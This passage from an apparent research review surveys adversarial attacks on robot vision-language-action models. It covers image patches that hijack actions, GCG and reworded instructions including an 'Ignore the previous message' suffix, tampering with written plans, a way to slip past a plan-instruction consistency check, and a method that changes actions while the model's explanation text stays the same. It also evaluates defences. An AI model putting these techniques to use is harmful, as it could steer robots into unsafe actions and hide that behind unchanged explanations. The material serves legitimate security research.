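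The attack's objective has two parts. The first reduces the similarity between the clean and attacked features, with up to three times the weight on the regions that receive the most encoder attention, which tend to include the robot's arm. The second makes the features at the patch resemble an arm, alternating between two targets, the vectors for words such as "robot" and "claw" and the average features of the real arm in the clean image. The attacker needs full access only to the surrogate, the model used to compute the patch.

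Fu and colleagues computed a patch on the Spatial version of OpenVLA and tested it on four versions each of OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA. UniVLA learns a shared internal code for actions from videos, and CronusVLA uses several camera frames to predict continuous movements. The averages below come from their published failure rates, and the OpenVLA column includes the Spatial version used to compute the patch.

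| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 95.0% | 91.8% |
| Random noise | 68.2% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| Picture of a robot arm | 50.0% | 89.7% | 90.0% |
| UADA on three position values | 2.9% | 81.7% | 87.3% |
| VLA-Hijack | 0.1% | 26.5% | 79.0% |

The UADA patch worked on all versions of OpenVLA but did fairly little to the other two models, UniVLA and CronusVLA. This fits Fu and colleagues' view that patches computed from action errors are too closely adapted to the surrogate model's action format. VLA-Hijack did far more damage to UniVLA than UADA did, but CronusVLA kept most of its success rate, so the attack does not transfer well to every model.

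The evidence that the attack works by misleading the model about its arm is weaker. A plain picture of an arm reduced OpenVLA's performance by about 18 points more than random noise did, but reduced UniVLA's by only 3.5 points more, so a patch clearly needs to do more than look like an arm. When Fu and colleagues removed the part of the objective that disrupts the original features, the attack on UniVLA lost nearly all its effect. That part resembles EDPA and ADVLA, apart from the extra weight on high-attention regions. The patch may still act as a false arm, but general disruption of the features seems to cause much of the damage. Fu and colleagues selected the three models for their different action formats and did not vary the encoder separately, so the experiment can't show whether the patch would transfer to a very different encoder.

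Results for the older attack, UADA, also conflict. Wang and colleagues computed UADA patches from photographs of real robots and reported that OpenVLA's task success in LIBERO fell to 0% when they tested these patches on it. In Fu and colleagues' version of that experiment, OpenVLA still succeeded about 64% of the time. Differences in patch placement or optimisation length might explain the gap. Until somebody reconciles the two results, VLA-Hijack's advantage over UADA is less certain than the damage VLA-Hijack does.

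### Could the later stages have corrected the shift?

EDPA and ADVLA show that shifted features are enough to make the robot fail. An attacker may not need the robot's exact encoder. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, patches computed on each model's public base version still cut the fine-tuned OpenVLA's success rate to 25.0%. OpenVLA-OFT fell to 70.3% and π0 to 76.1%, but both lost much less than when the attacker had the fine-tuned encoder.

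But these results don't show that the later stages are sound. A more robust backbone might have ignored the shifted features, or relied more on the rest of the image.

Whether a backbone could recover the tin's position depends on what the attack did to the encoder's features. If the features no longer contain the position, no backbone can recover it from that image. If they still contain it along with a large misleading component, a better backbone could separate the two. Researchers could check which case holds by training a small network to read object positions from the attacked features. The success rates of EDPA, ADVLA and VLA-Hijack don't distinguish between the two cases.

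Attention maps from the EDPA experiments suggest that the backbone is involved. The researchers put the patch in the top left corner and looked at how much attention three instruction tokens gave each image region. With a clean image or a patch of random noise, the tokens in OpenVLA's first layer attended to the arm and the relevant objects. With the EDPA patch, they attended mostly to that corner, and the same pattern appeared in the last layer.

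So the backbone gave less weight to regions that the patch did not cover. This is similar to the tampering experiment in FlipVLA, where the backbone's first block turned altered visual keys into a wrong action. The encoder may still be partly to blame, because it combines information from across the image, so the patch may have corrupted the vectors for the uncovered regions too. Attention weights also don't prove that the misplaced attention caused the wrong movement.

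The attacks also do not show which component amplifies the image change, because these experiments mainly measure whether the robot completes its task. The success rate could be the same whether the encoder greatly magnifies a small pixel change or the backbone responds too strongly to a small feature change.

### Hardening only the encoder

EDPA's developers also ran something close to a repair test. They fine-tuned OpenVLA's vision encoder and left the backbone unchanged. If E₀ is the original encoder, E the new one, x a clean image and x ⊕ δ the same image with a patch, the training minimises:

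½ ‖E(x) − E₀(x)‖² + ½ ‖E(x ⊕ δ) − E₀(x)‖²

The first term keeps the new encoder's output for clean images close to the old output, which the backbone has learned to use. The second trains the encoder to produce the same output when a patch is present. The researchers trained on patches from all stages of EDPA's optimisation and restarted from a random patch every 1,000 iterations so the encoder would not adapt to just one pattern.

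They then tested the new encoder against EDPA, the two attacks from Wang and colleagues, and random noise. The last column shows the result of the repair formula, which is the success regained divided by the success lost to the attack with the original encoder.

| Patch | Original encoder | Hardened encoder | Share of lost success recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 73.3% | – |
| Random noise | 53.3% | 72.9% | 91% |
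| EDPA | 0% | 34.2% | 46% |
| UPA | 2.6% | 38.6% | 50% |
| UADA | 2.6% | 21.7% | 26% |

Hardening lowered success on clean images by about 1.5 points and raised success under EDPA by 34.2 points. That is a real improvement given that the researchers changed nothing after the encoder, but the robot's success rate under attack is still about 40 points below its original rate on clean images.

The averages combine very different results across suites. Under EDPA, the hardened model succeeded in 60.6% of Spatial episodes but only 8.8% of Long ones. Without an attack, the original model succeeded in 85.9% and 51.9%, respectively. A long task requires more correct movements in a row, so if the hardened encoder removes only part of each error, the remaining error may still be enough to make the task fail.

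Most of the missing 40 points must come from the adversarial pattern itself. The patch can also lower success by covering an object the robot needs to see, a problem noted in the EDPA paper. However, a random-noise patch of the same size lowered the hardened model's success by only 0.4 points, which suggests that covering objects matters little on average.

Beyond that, the cause is unclear. The hardened encoder may still produce badly shifted features, which would mean the repair was incomplete. Or the remaining shift may be small, and the backbone may be too sensitive to it. The researchers report success rates but not the size of the remaining shift, which would help distinguish these explanations.

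The training method could also leave harmful shifts in place. It penalises squared distance in the features equally in every direction, while the backbone may be very sensitive to some directions and barely sensitive to others. UADA, which uses the backbone's gradients, did more damage to the hardened model than EDPA did, which would make sense if it exploited the sensitive directions. But UPA also uses those gradients and did the least damage of the three, so this can't be the full explanation.

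Testing a repair properly also requires a new attack on the repaired model. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* does not state that the researchers recomputed EDPA, UADA or UPA against the hardened encoder. Training the encoder on many EDPA patches is not a substitute for this. If the test patches were computed against the original encoder, 34.2% is the success rate against an attacker who didn't know about the defence, and one who did would probably do more damage.

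The 46% recovery is therefore best read as an optimistic estimate of what this particular repair achieves. It is too uncertain to show that 46% of the vulnerability comes from the encoder, and the shares recovered by repairing different parts needn't sum to 100% anyway.

### Encoders that have never controlled a robot

If the encoder's weakness came only from training on pictures of robot arms, general vision-language models should not share it. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four such models (Qwen2.5-VL, Granite-Vision, FastVLM and Phi-3.5-Vision) through their vision encoders alone. These models describe images in words and have no action head.

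Zini and colleagues attacked each of 1,000 photographs with 50 iterations of FGSM. In one version, the attacker pushed the encoder's output as far as possible from its original value. In the other, the attacker tried to match the encoder's output for a second, randomly chosen photograph. A separate language model then compared the captions and judged whether the attack had worked.

At a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the first version changed the caption's meaning in 93.0% to 99.8% of cases. The second was much less reliable. Across all budgets, it produced a caption that matched the chosen photograph in at most 25.0% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL, 47.1% for Granite-Vision and 2.0% for Phi-3.5-Vision, even though the first version changed at least 93% of Phi-3.5-Vision's captions.

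So encoders can be easy to disrupt without any robot training, and overfitting to robot arms is unlikely to fully explain the vulnerability. Overfitting might still explain why the patches in the robot studies look like arms. The comparison is loose, because the budget was higher than in ADVLA and a wrong caption isn't equivalent to a failed task. Zini and colleagues also report no random-noise control, so some of the changed captions might reflect ordinary variation in wording or errors by the judge.

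The difference between the two versions also matters for robots. EDPA and ADVLA resemble the first, since any sufficiently wrong movement counts as a successful attack. They make the robot fail almost every time, but that doesn't imply that an attacker with access only to the encoder could make the arm pick up a particular object. That would require features with a specific meaning to the backbone, which the caption results suggest are harder to produce.

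The study also shows why attackers favor the vision encoder, which held between 1.6% and 18% of each model's parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder attack took about 100 seconds per image, while an attack through the whole model ran for over 20 minutes without success. The encoder may simply take less compute to attack, even where the backbone is equally vulnerable.

### Keeping the actions stable instead of the features

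EDPA's defence assumes that if the features stay the same, the actions will too. An alternative is to train the model to produce the same action from the original and altered images, even if their features differ. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, but for moved cameras, an ordinary disturbance rather than an attack.

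They rendered the same simulated scene from two camera positions and trained π0.5 on both. π0.5 uses flow matching, so at each step it predicts a direction in which to shift a noisy movement. The researchers added a penalty for any difference between the directions predicted from the two views:

‖v(A, moved view) − v(A, normal view)‖²

Here A is the same noisy movement in both cases. Training only on the normal view gave 91.1% success on standard LIBERO but 16.8% on the camera tests of LIBERO-Plus. Training on both views without the penalty raised success on the camera tests to 79.8%, and adding the penalty raised it to 87.2%. When Huang and colleagues used the penalty to compare views of different scenes, success fell to 25.8%, so the benefit depended on both views showing the same physical situation. On a real robot with cameras in new positions, the penalty increased successes from 48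 to 67 out of 90.

Most of the simulated gain came from the extra views, and the action penalty added 7.4 points. Huang and colleagues also tried methods that act on the features, with little success. One forced visual information through a narrow channel designed to stay stable between views, and it reached 67.4%, compared with 71.4% for ordinary training on the same data. They describe these trials as exploratory and don't claim to have ruled out such methods. The 7.4-point gain is good evidence that an action penalty helps with moved cameras, but these results aren't a fair comparison between methods that act on actions and methods that act on features.

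The idea could also apply to patches. A defender could penalise the difference between the model's actions on clean and patched images, and recompute the patch as training proceeds. If the whole model were trainable, the encoder could learn to suppress the disturbance or the backbone could learn to ignore it. That might produce a safer robot than hardening the encoder alone, but it would be harder to tell which part had caused the vulnerability.

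## How much damage can altered instructions do?

Text attacks on OpenVLA make between 40% and 82% of simulated episodes fail, depending on how the instruction is edited. Many newer models seem much less sensitive to wording, but in several tests this is because the instruction has little influence on what the robot does, so low sensitivity doesn't by itself show that a model is robust.

### Searching for harmful words

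Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't change it by a tiny amount, as they can by shifting a pixel by 2/255. Text attacks therefore often use greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which researchers first developed to attack chatbots. The model represents each token as a vector, and the gradient shows which changes to that vector would raise the harm score. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist real tokens, runs the model with each one in place, keeps the one with the highest harm score, and repeats the process with the new text.

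According to Yan and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (Jones, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presented the first GCG-based text attack on VLA models. Jones and colleagues also optimised text on one model and transferred it to others. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists optimised suffixes, which the attacker adds to the end of an instruction, among the ways to manipulate a robot model.

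Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, so an attacker who wants forbidden text has to get past the refusal. OpenVLA has no such refusal, because its seven output tokens encode a movement. But a chatbot attack has succeeded once the forbidden text appears, while a single wrong command moves the robot's arm only slightly, and whether that movement does any harm depends on what is on the table.

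Control over the action can therefore mean forcing the model to output one chosen command for one image, or keeping its commands wrong for long enough to ruin the task. The instruction stays the same throughout an episode, but the image changes at every step, so a suffix optimised on the opening image may lose its effect once the arm has moved.

### Text, image and joint attacks on the same model

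Yan and colleagues attacked one fine-tuned OpenVLA model through its text, its images and both together. Besides plain GCG, they tried four versions that each allow only one type of edit and require replacements to be the same part of speech, so the instruction stays readable. In one example, "the black bowl" became "the one", and the robot headed for the top drawer but grasped the wrong object. They also tried three additions that need no access to the model.

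| Input attacked | Attack | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Random code added at the end | 82.3% |
| Text | Plain GCG | 79.2% |
| Text | Pronoun or vague noun in place of the object | 74.1% |
| Text | "Ignore the previous message" added at the end | 71.3% |
| Text | Changed colour, size or material | 56.4% |
| Text | Negation or altered comparison | 52.3% |
| Text | Misleading order added at the start | 40.5% |
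| Text | Vaguer position or quantity words | 39.9% |
| Image | Six kinds of random noise | 48.5% to 84.9% |
| Image | Patch that imitates a small object | 75.4% |
| Image | Patch on the robot's arm | 100% |
| Both | Joint attack, four variants | 95.6% to 100% |

The text and image results overlap a good deal. Random code did slightly more damage than GCG, a gradient-based attack, so an attacker who only wants the robot to fail may not need gradients.

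The failure rates include episodes that OpenVLA would have failed anyway, and the study gives no failure rate for the unattacked model. In other tests that rate is about 23.5%, so the weakest text attacks may add only 16 or 17 points. On the Long suite, OpenVLA failed 41.5% of episodes with the misleading prefix. *RedVLA* cites a success rate of 53.7% on that suite without an attack, which is a failure rate of 46.3%, so the prefix may have had no effect there. The samples are also small. The published percentages for the text attacks are consistent with about 24 to 42 episodes per suite.

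A bigger problem is that some of these edits change the task, whereas shifting the brightness of a soup tin by 8 steps doesn't change the correct movement. If an attacker adds "do not" to "open the middle drawer", a robot that leaves the drawer shut has arguably done the right thing, but the benchmark counts it as a failure. Replacing "red" with "blue" causes the same problem. The vague-noun attack is a fairer test in principle, though a person might not know which object "the one" refers to either.

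The arm patch alone already made the robot fail in every episode, so the joint attack could not do better, even though it looks strongest. The joint attack's objective is the change in similarity between image regions and words. The EDPA patch attack uses the same quantity, called L_align, but the joint attack can also edit the words. Yan and colleagues conclude that breaking this match is both sufficient and necessary to make the robot fail. It is hard to accept that it is necessary, because EDPA patches made OpenVLA fail even without L_align in the objective, although such a patch could still disturb the match as a side effect.

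It is also unclear what the joint attack did. The results are in a grid with suites as both rows and columns, and the cells that pair a suite with itself are blank. This suggests that the researchers combined instructions from one suite with scenes from another. If so, the object named in the instruction may often have been missing from the scene, and near-total failure would be weak evidence about robustness.

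### A small drop for a strange reason

*LIBERO-Plus* uses a language model to rewrite instructions while keeping the task the same. Some rewrites add irrelevant context, some change how much reasoning the instruction requires, and others replace the names of objects with descriptions. One rewrite describes a plate as a "flat surface used for holding food" and the stove by its role in adjusting heat for cooking.

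Rewriting the instructions this way lowered success by an average of 25.3 percentage points across ten models, the second-smallest drop among the benchmark's seven kinds of disturbance. OpenVLA-OFT fell by only 15.6 points, from 97.1% to 81.5%. The original OpenVLA was the main exception, falling from 76.5% to 26.8%, which fits the damage that text attacks did to it in the previous experiment.

The benchmark's developers considered three explanations for OpenVLA-OFT's result: the model might understand unusual wording, pick out a few keywords, or hardly use the instruction. They thought the keyword explanation unlikely, because replacing the keywords with descriptions made almost no difference. To choose between the other two, they removed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Object suite stayed about the same, which suggests that the model hardly used the instruction there.

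They then changed the goal in a scene where the robot had learned to pick up the alphabet soup, asking for the butter instead and changing the success criterion to match. Success fell almost to zero, with the largest drop for OpenVLA-OFT. In nearly all the episodes they examined, the robot still carried out the old task and picked up the soup.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports the same behaviour with a meaningless instruction. Given "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot still picked up the salad dressing and put it in the basket. It reached for the usual spot even when the researchers had taken the salad dressing away. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) also found that models given a new instruction in a familiar scene tended to perform a task they had learned there instead.

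A model can look robust to language attacks only because it ignores its instructions. If its actions don't depend on the text, no change to the text can alter them, and GCG has no gradient to follow. The model would get a perfect score on every rewording test, but it would also fail to switch objects when the instruction named a different one.

A proper test checks that the robot does the same thing when an instruction's wording changes but its meaning doesn't, and does something different when the meaning changes. Rewording tests check only the first.

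### The same weights can follow the instruction in one scene and not in another

The suites differ in how much the model needs the instruction. In the Goal suite, the scene stays the same, so only the instruction identifies the right task. In the Object suite, each target comes with its own set of surrounding objects, so the model can learn to recognise the task from the picture.

*LIBERO-Plus*'s results by suite, from its final set of tasks, show the difference. The figures are success rates with rewritten instructions.

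| Model | Object | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 99.0% | 53.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.5% | 47.6% |
| UniVLA | 86.9% | 45.6% |
| π0 | 70.0% | 39.3% |
| OpenVLA | 21.0% | 21.5% |

OpenVLA-OFT averages 97.1% on undisturbed LIBERO, so a weak clean score on Goal can't explain a gap of 46 points. Averaging over suites mixes tasks where the model needs the instruction with tasks where it doesn't. For example, in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a modified version of π0 that received only "do something" as its instruction succeeded in 96.2% of Object episodes and 5.4% of Goal episodes, and averaged 62.5% over the four suites.

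In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested this more directly. They kept the starting scene fixed, replaced the instruction with one for another task possible in that scene, and checked which task the robot completed. A single OpenVLA-OFT model, trained on all four suites, completed the swapped task in 98% of episodes in Goal scenes and 0% in Object scenes. With unreadable instructions, it completed the original task in 10% of Goal episodes and 100% of Object episodes.

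So the backbone can process the instruction. The same weights follow it almost perfectly in one setting and disregard it in another. (The Goal result is hard to square with the blank-instruction test in *LIBERO-Plus*, whose developers report a significant drop only on the Long suite.)

π0.5 behaved differently in the Object scenes. It completed the swapped task in 28% of episodes, the original task in 30%, and neither in 42%. With unreadable text, its success there was 62% to 72%, well below OpenVLA-OFT's. On a test that only garbled the instruction, π0.5 would look less robust, although it is the model that responds to the instruction at least some of the time.

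Xie and Alanwar suspected that training data decides how much weight a model gives the instruction. They tried to show this by training a model on Goal tasks with a coloured square in the corner of every image, one colour per task, so that the image alone identified the task. The model still followed a conflicting instruction in 92% of episodes, against 93% for a model trained without squares, so the visual cue did not make it ignore the instruction. They think the model could already use the instruction when this training began, so it never needed to learn the colours. Their account still fits the differences between suites, but they haven't shown that predictable scenes cause a model to ignore language.

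### Where the instruction matters, one word can be enough

The rewritten instructions in *LIBERO-Plus* are more like random noise than an attack, since nobody chose them for the damage they do. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) looked for the wordings that matter most. They had a language model generate many versions of each instruction, then tested pairs that differed by one edit, running each version 50 times for π0.5.

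π0.5 turned on the stove in every episode when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" cost it 56 points. A version of π0 that had trained on rephrased instructions, precisely to reduce this problem, still gained 44 points when "Pepsi" became "pepsi". That is hard to explain by meaning, and Watts and Cui suspect that the model reacts to particular tokens.

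The researchers tested 426 pairs for π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they expect about 21 differences to appear significant by chance. Some of the smaller effects may not be real, but a change from 100% to 2% over 50 episodes each is not due to chance.

By comparison, ordinary paraphrases had almost no effect in Xie and Alanwar's Goal scenes, where π0.5 followed 97% of the original instructions and 96% of the paraphrases. A typical paraphrase can be harmless even if a search finds one that causes severe failures, just as random pixel noise can be harmless at a perturbation budget where PGD is not.

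Sensitivity also depended on whether π0.5's final training set included the task. Convoluted wording lowered success from 97% to 47% on tasks in that set. On other tasks, success was 52% with the standard wording and 48% with the convoluted wording, too close to tell apart. Watts and Cui suggest that the model attends to language only where it has been trained to. If so, the similar success rates on the other tasks are another case of insensitivity to language that looks like robustness.

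Some of the lost success can be recovered without changing the network. Watts and Cui had a language model derive 10 to 20 rules from the results, such as keeping "plate" and never writing "dish", and another model rewrote each instruction once before the episode. This raised π0's success on new tasks by a relative 16% to 27%. The convoluted instructions in their tests came from a model asked to complicate the wording. A harder test would be an attacker who knew about the rewriting step and searched for instructions that still cause failures after it.

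### One extra clause stops OpenVLA-OFT

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with four changes to the instruction: paraphrases, missing details, typing errors and distractor clauses. The distractor test keeps the original instruction and adds one, two or three irrelevant clauses. Each change has three levels of severity, with 200 episodes at each level.

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 92.5% of undisturbed episodes. It kept 64% to 67% of that success rate when instructions were paraphrased, lacked details or contained typing errors. With distractor clauses it kept 0.4%, succeeding in two of 600 episodes, and a single clause was enough to cause the collapse. AVA-VLA also collapsed, succeeding in eight of 600 episodes. The other five models each kept more than 60% of their undisturbed success rate, averaged over the three levels.

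The drop to between 64% and 67% may have little to do with language. OpenVLA-OFT's success also fell to 70.0% when Chen and colleagues compressed the images very lightly, and most other mild disturbances in the benchmark lowered it by a similar amount. Some of the loss could come from how the disturbed episodes ran, but the near-total failure under distractor clauses is far too large to explain that way.

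This result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the model ignores its instruction. A quarter of the episodes came from the Object suite, where a similarly trained OpenVLA-OFT succeeded every time with gibberish instructions. In this test, the model failed nearly every time when given a correct instruction with one extra clause. The text must therefore be able to affect the action, even in scenes where the model doesn't use the text's meaning to choose the object.

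Length alone is unlikely to be the reason. The rewritten instructions in *LIBERO-Plus* can also be much longer than the originals, and a version of OpenVLA-OFT still had a 98.5% success rate on Object with them. The extra clause might name a competing object, or its format might be unlike anything in the training data. The fault could also lie in the software that connects the model to the benchmark, because Chen and colleagues test the model and this software together. They do not identify the cause, but suggest examining the instruction format, attention and training data.

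UniVLA uses the same pair of vision encoders as OpenVLA-OFT and the same type of language model, Llama 2, but it kept about 65% of its clean success with distractor clauses. The backbone's architecture is therefore not enough to cause the collapse. The remaining possible causes are the training, the way the model produces actions and the test software. Researchers could separate some of these by adding a neutral clause or a meaningless one of the same length at either end of the instruction and recording which object the arm approaches.

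### What this says about the language backbone

Most rewordings do limited damage, but this doesn't show that the backbone is robust, because the backbone also processes the image vectors.

Low sensitivity to text is no evidence that the vision encoder, rather than the backbone, is responsible when an image attack succeeds. Suppose a backbone multiplies any disturbance in the image vectors by 5 and any disturbance in the text by 0. Every text attack fails, so the backbone appears perfectly robust, but it still turns a small shift in the encoder's output into a large error.

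The text positions inside the backbone can carry visual errors, as they did in the FlipVLA experiment. A model's action can therefore depend on those positions even when the words themselves have little effect on it.

High sensitivity is just as ambiguous, because a working model should change its action completely when the instruction changes from soup to butter. *When Vision Overrides Language* proposes strengthening this response by combining the model's actions with those of a second policy that never receives the instruction. This helped models follow new instructions, but it might also give a harmful suffix more influence over the arm, which nobody seems to have tested.

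To measure how the backbone handles visual errors, researchers would have to keep the text fixed and disturb the image vectors after the encoder, by amounts that a real attack on the camera image could produce. Text attacks and tests on the plans that some models generate can't replace that experiment.

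## Does the reasoning text a model writes open another way in?

Attackers can exploit the reasoning text in at least one model, DeepThinkVLA. Replacing the object names in its written plan, and changing nothing else, lowered success from 97.3% to 76.5% on tasks where only language identifies the goal. A patch in the camera image can also change some models' plans enough to make the robot carry out the attacker's task. But attackers can also change the robot's movement without changing the plan's text.

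### How the plan reaches the action

DeepThinkVLA computes its movements in two steps, which Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, describe in detail. The model first writes a short plan, one token at a time, based on the image and the instruction. For "turn on the stove", the plan lists where the stove, its knob and the arm are, and ends with "Turn the knob on the stove." The model then computes ten movements in a single pass from the image, the instruction and the plan together. The robot carries them out, and the model writes a new plan. In symbols:

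plan ~ P(plan | image, instruction)

action ~ P(action | plan, image, instruction)

The plan is an entry point because it is an input to the second step. Anyone who controls the software between the two steps can edit the plan without touching the camera or the instruction. An attacker with that much access could probably edit the motor commands too. Someone who can only alter the image has to get the model to write a different plan.

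The plan could also filter out small disturbances. Words are discrete, so a disturbance can shift the image features slightly without changing any word in the plan. If the movement depended on the plan alone, such a disturbance would have no effect. But the second step also uses the image, so the disturbance can still affect the action directly. The plan also greatly amplifies a disturbance that is just large enough to change a word, such as "soup" to "sauce".

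### Swapping the object in the plan

To test how much the plan matters, Trinh and colleagues used an entity swap on the instruction, the plan or both. A program replaces each object name that appears on a list of 29 with another name from the list, using the same replacement throughout the text. They ran 600 episodes per condition on the ten Goal tasks of LIBERO.

| Instruction | Plan | Success rate |
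|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last two rows, the robot gets the same wrong instruction, but a correct plan recovers 47.8 of the 85.8 lost points (56%), and all ten tasks improve. If the plan only repeated what the model could already get from the image, changing it would have made no difference, so the content of the plan influences the movement.

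The plan had less influence than the researchers expected. Before the run, they predicted that success with a correct plan would be only 5 to 15 points below the clean rate, but the gap was 38.0 points. The wrong instruction may still have affected the action directly, or the conflict between the instruction and the plan may itself have reduced success. The software that inserts a plan also duplicated the markers around it. This made little difference in a check of one movement, but nobody measured its effect on success.

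Swapping only the instruction lowered the result by 38.0 points, and swapping only the plan lowered it by 20.8. Trinh and colleagues considered the comparison too weak to test with ten tasks, so the larger drop may not mean that the instruction matters more. The swaps also differed because the plan got new replacement names in each episode, while the instruction kept the same ones for a whole batch.

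The 20.8 points may understate what a deliberate attacker could do. Most of the 29 objects aren't in the Goal scene, so the swapped plan often names something the robot can't act on, whereas an attacker would presumably pick an object that is present. The researchers looked at five episodes of the stove task with swapped plans, which are only enough for a hint. The robot still turned on the stove when the plan named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which were there. Both times the plan named the cream cheese, which was on the table, the robot went for it and failed the task.

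Like attacks on the instruction, the swap does the most damage when the scene doesn't reveal the task. In an earlier run across all four suites, it lowered scores by 19.3 points on Goal, 6.2 on Spatial, 4.7 on Long and 3.2 on Object, an average of about 8. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, a later paper by the same group, also reports a loss of about 8 points.

The earlier run included other ways of corrupting the plan: shuffling its sentences, reversing direction words, inserting random tokens, adding irrelevant text, and having a language model write a plausible but wrong plan. The entity swap did the most damage, which is a little surprising given that some of the other plans were deliberately misleading. It may have done more damage than random tokens because DeepThinkVLA falls back on the image and instruction when the plan is unreadable, and goes wrong more often when the plan is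 fluent and names the wrong thing.

Because the robot's actions depend on the written plan, people can also correct the robot by changing the plan. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment by Zawalski and colleagues on another model that writes plans. Rewriting that model's plans using human feedback raised its success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. If plans had no effect on actions, tampering with them wouldn't change what the robot does, but people couldn't use them to correct it either.

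### A patch that changes the plan

An attacker doesn't need access to the text if an image can make the model write the wrong plan. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with patches that lie on the table like a cloth or a placemat. Its goal is more demanding than that of most of the image attacks so far, because the robot has to complete a particular task the attacker chose, such as picking up a Coke can when the user asked for an orange.

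They attacked three models. InstructVLA writes its plan in words, MolmoAct produces a path across the image, and GraspVLA produces a box around the target object and a grasp position. All three encode the plan as a series of tokens, so the same objective works for each. With r*₁, r*₂ and so on as the tokens of the plan the attacker wants, the patch minimises:

L_plan = −Σ_t log P(r*_t | earlier tokens of r*, patched image, instruction)

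The full attack adds a second term that pulls the movement towards the one the attacker wants. The table gives the share of simulated trials in which the robot completed the attacker's task.

| What the patch optimises | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Action only | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Plan only | 49.5% | 4.0% | 69.0% |
| Plan and action | 48.1% | 33.7% | 75.8% |

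On MolmoAct and GraspVLA, attacking the plan worked far better than attacking the action directly. This wasn't the case on InstructVLA, where changing the plan wasn't enough. The model wrote the attacker's plan, but its movements became repetitive and rarely completed the task.

For the other two models, there is good evidence that the damage flows through the plan in GraspVLA, but it is less clear in MolmoAct. In a separate test without a patch, Huang and colleagues paired the plan for one object with the instruction for another. GraspVLA completed the plan's task in 94.2% of trials and the instruction's task in none. MolmoAct showed no clear preference for the plan or the instruction, yet the plan-only patch still hijacked it about half the time. Some of this discrepancy may arise because the two experiments did not use all the same tasks. But the patch is also in the image that the model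 uses to compute the movement, so part of its effect could bypass the plan.

The attack also works with a printed patch, at least on GraspVLA. The user asked for a carrot, and the attacker wanted the robot to pick up a knife. When the patch lay uncovered on the table, it changed at least one of the model's plans in 13 of 15 trials, and the robot picked up the knife in 5. When objects stood on the patch, the robot picked up the knife in 19 of 50 trials, or 17 of 50 when the researchers made the patch look more like an ordinary picture.

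### Checking the plan against the instruction

TRAP creates a mismatch between the instruction, which mentions a carrot, and the plan, which points to a knife. Huang and colleagues built detectors that check for such mismatches. For GraspVLA, a separate object detector locates the object named in the instruction, and a program compares its position with the box in the plan. This check rejected 92.5% of attacks, but also about one in eight harmless plans.

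An attacker who knows about the check may be able to get past it. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh and colleagues tested a similar check on DeepThinkVLA. Their check relies almost entirely on whether the plan and the instruction mention the same object, and it flagged 98.9% of ordinary entity swaps. When they put the correct object's name back into the corrupted plan alongside the wrong one, the robot's success fell by as much as before, but the check flagged only 5.5% of cases, slightly less than the 6.3% it flagged with no attack. A stricter check might notice the extra name.

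Against pixel attacks on the image, the check did poorly without any such trick. When set to flag 10% of clean episodes, it caught only 19% to 38% of those under FGSM. Since it mostly compares object names, this suggests that the plans usually still named the right object while the robot was under attack. (Models that reason in a latent loop write no plan, so this kind of check can't be applied to them at all.)

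### The same words with a different movement

In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to change a model's action without changing the text it writes. They attacked InstructVLA and Alpamayo, an NVIDIA driving model that writes a short explanation and plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

Both models compute the text and the action from the same internal values, called hidden states. Many different hidden states produce the same sentence, so an attack could change the action without changing the words. Even with no attack, Alpamayo's most common explanation, about keeping its distance from the car in front, accompanied planned paths from 10 to 208 metres long.

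The researchers looked for a direction in the hidden states that changes the action strongly and the text hardly at all. They started with a direction to which the action is very sensitive, d_action, then found two directions that most affect the probability of the original words, and removed the part of d_action that lies along those two:

d_neutral = (d_action − P·d_action) / ‖d_action − P·d_action‖

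Here P projects onto the two text directions. Only 1.87% of d_action's length lay along them in Alpamayo and 5.28% in InstructVLA. These small overlaps are weak evidence of separation by themselves, because the hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and in Alpamayo even a random direction has an overlap of about 1%.

Pushing the hidden states is a better test. With pushes of equal size, d_neutral moved Alpamayo's path at least 44 times as far as the text directions did, while the text directions changed the word probabilities about 270 times as much as d_neutral did. In InstructVLA, which controls a robot arm, the difference in how far the action moved was only about fivefold. The separation between text and action therefore exists in both models but is much weaker in InstructVLA.

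The image attacks used 200 steps of PGD with full access to the model. Feng and colleagues compared three objectives: one that targets only the action, one that adds a penalty for changes to the text, and one that also steers the hidden states along d_neutral. "Same text" means every word matched.

| Objective | Alpamayo: same text | Alpamayo: same text and a new collision | InstructVLA: same text | InstructVLA: change in action |
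|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 9.5% | 4.5% | 72.5% | 2.04 |
| Action, with text penalty | 83.0% | 48.7% | 77.5% | 1.97 |
| Text penalty and steering | 89.5% | 52.6% | 85.0% | 1.73 |

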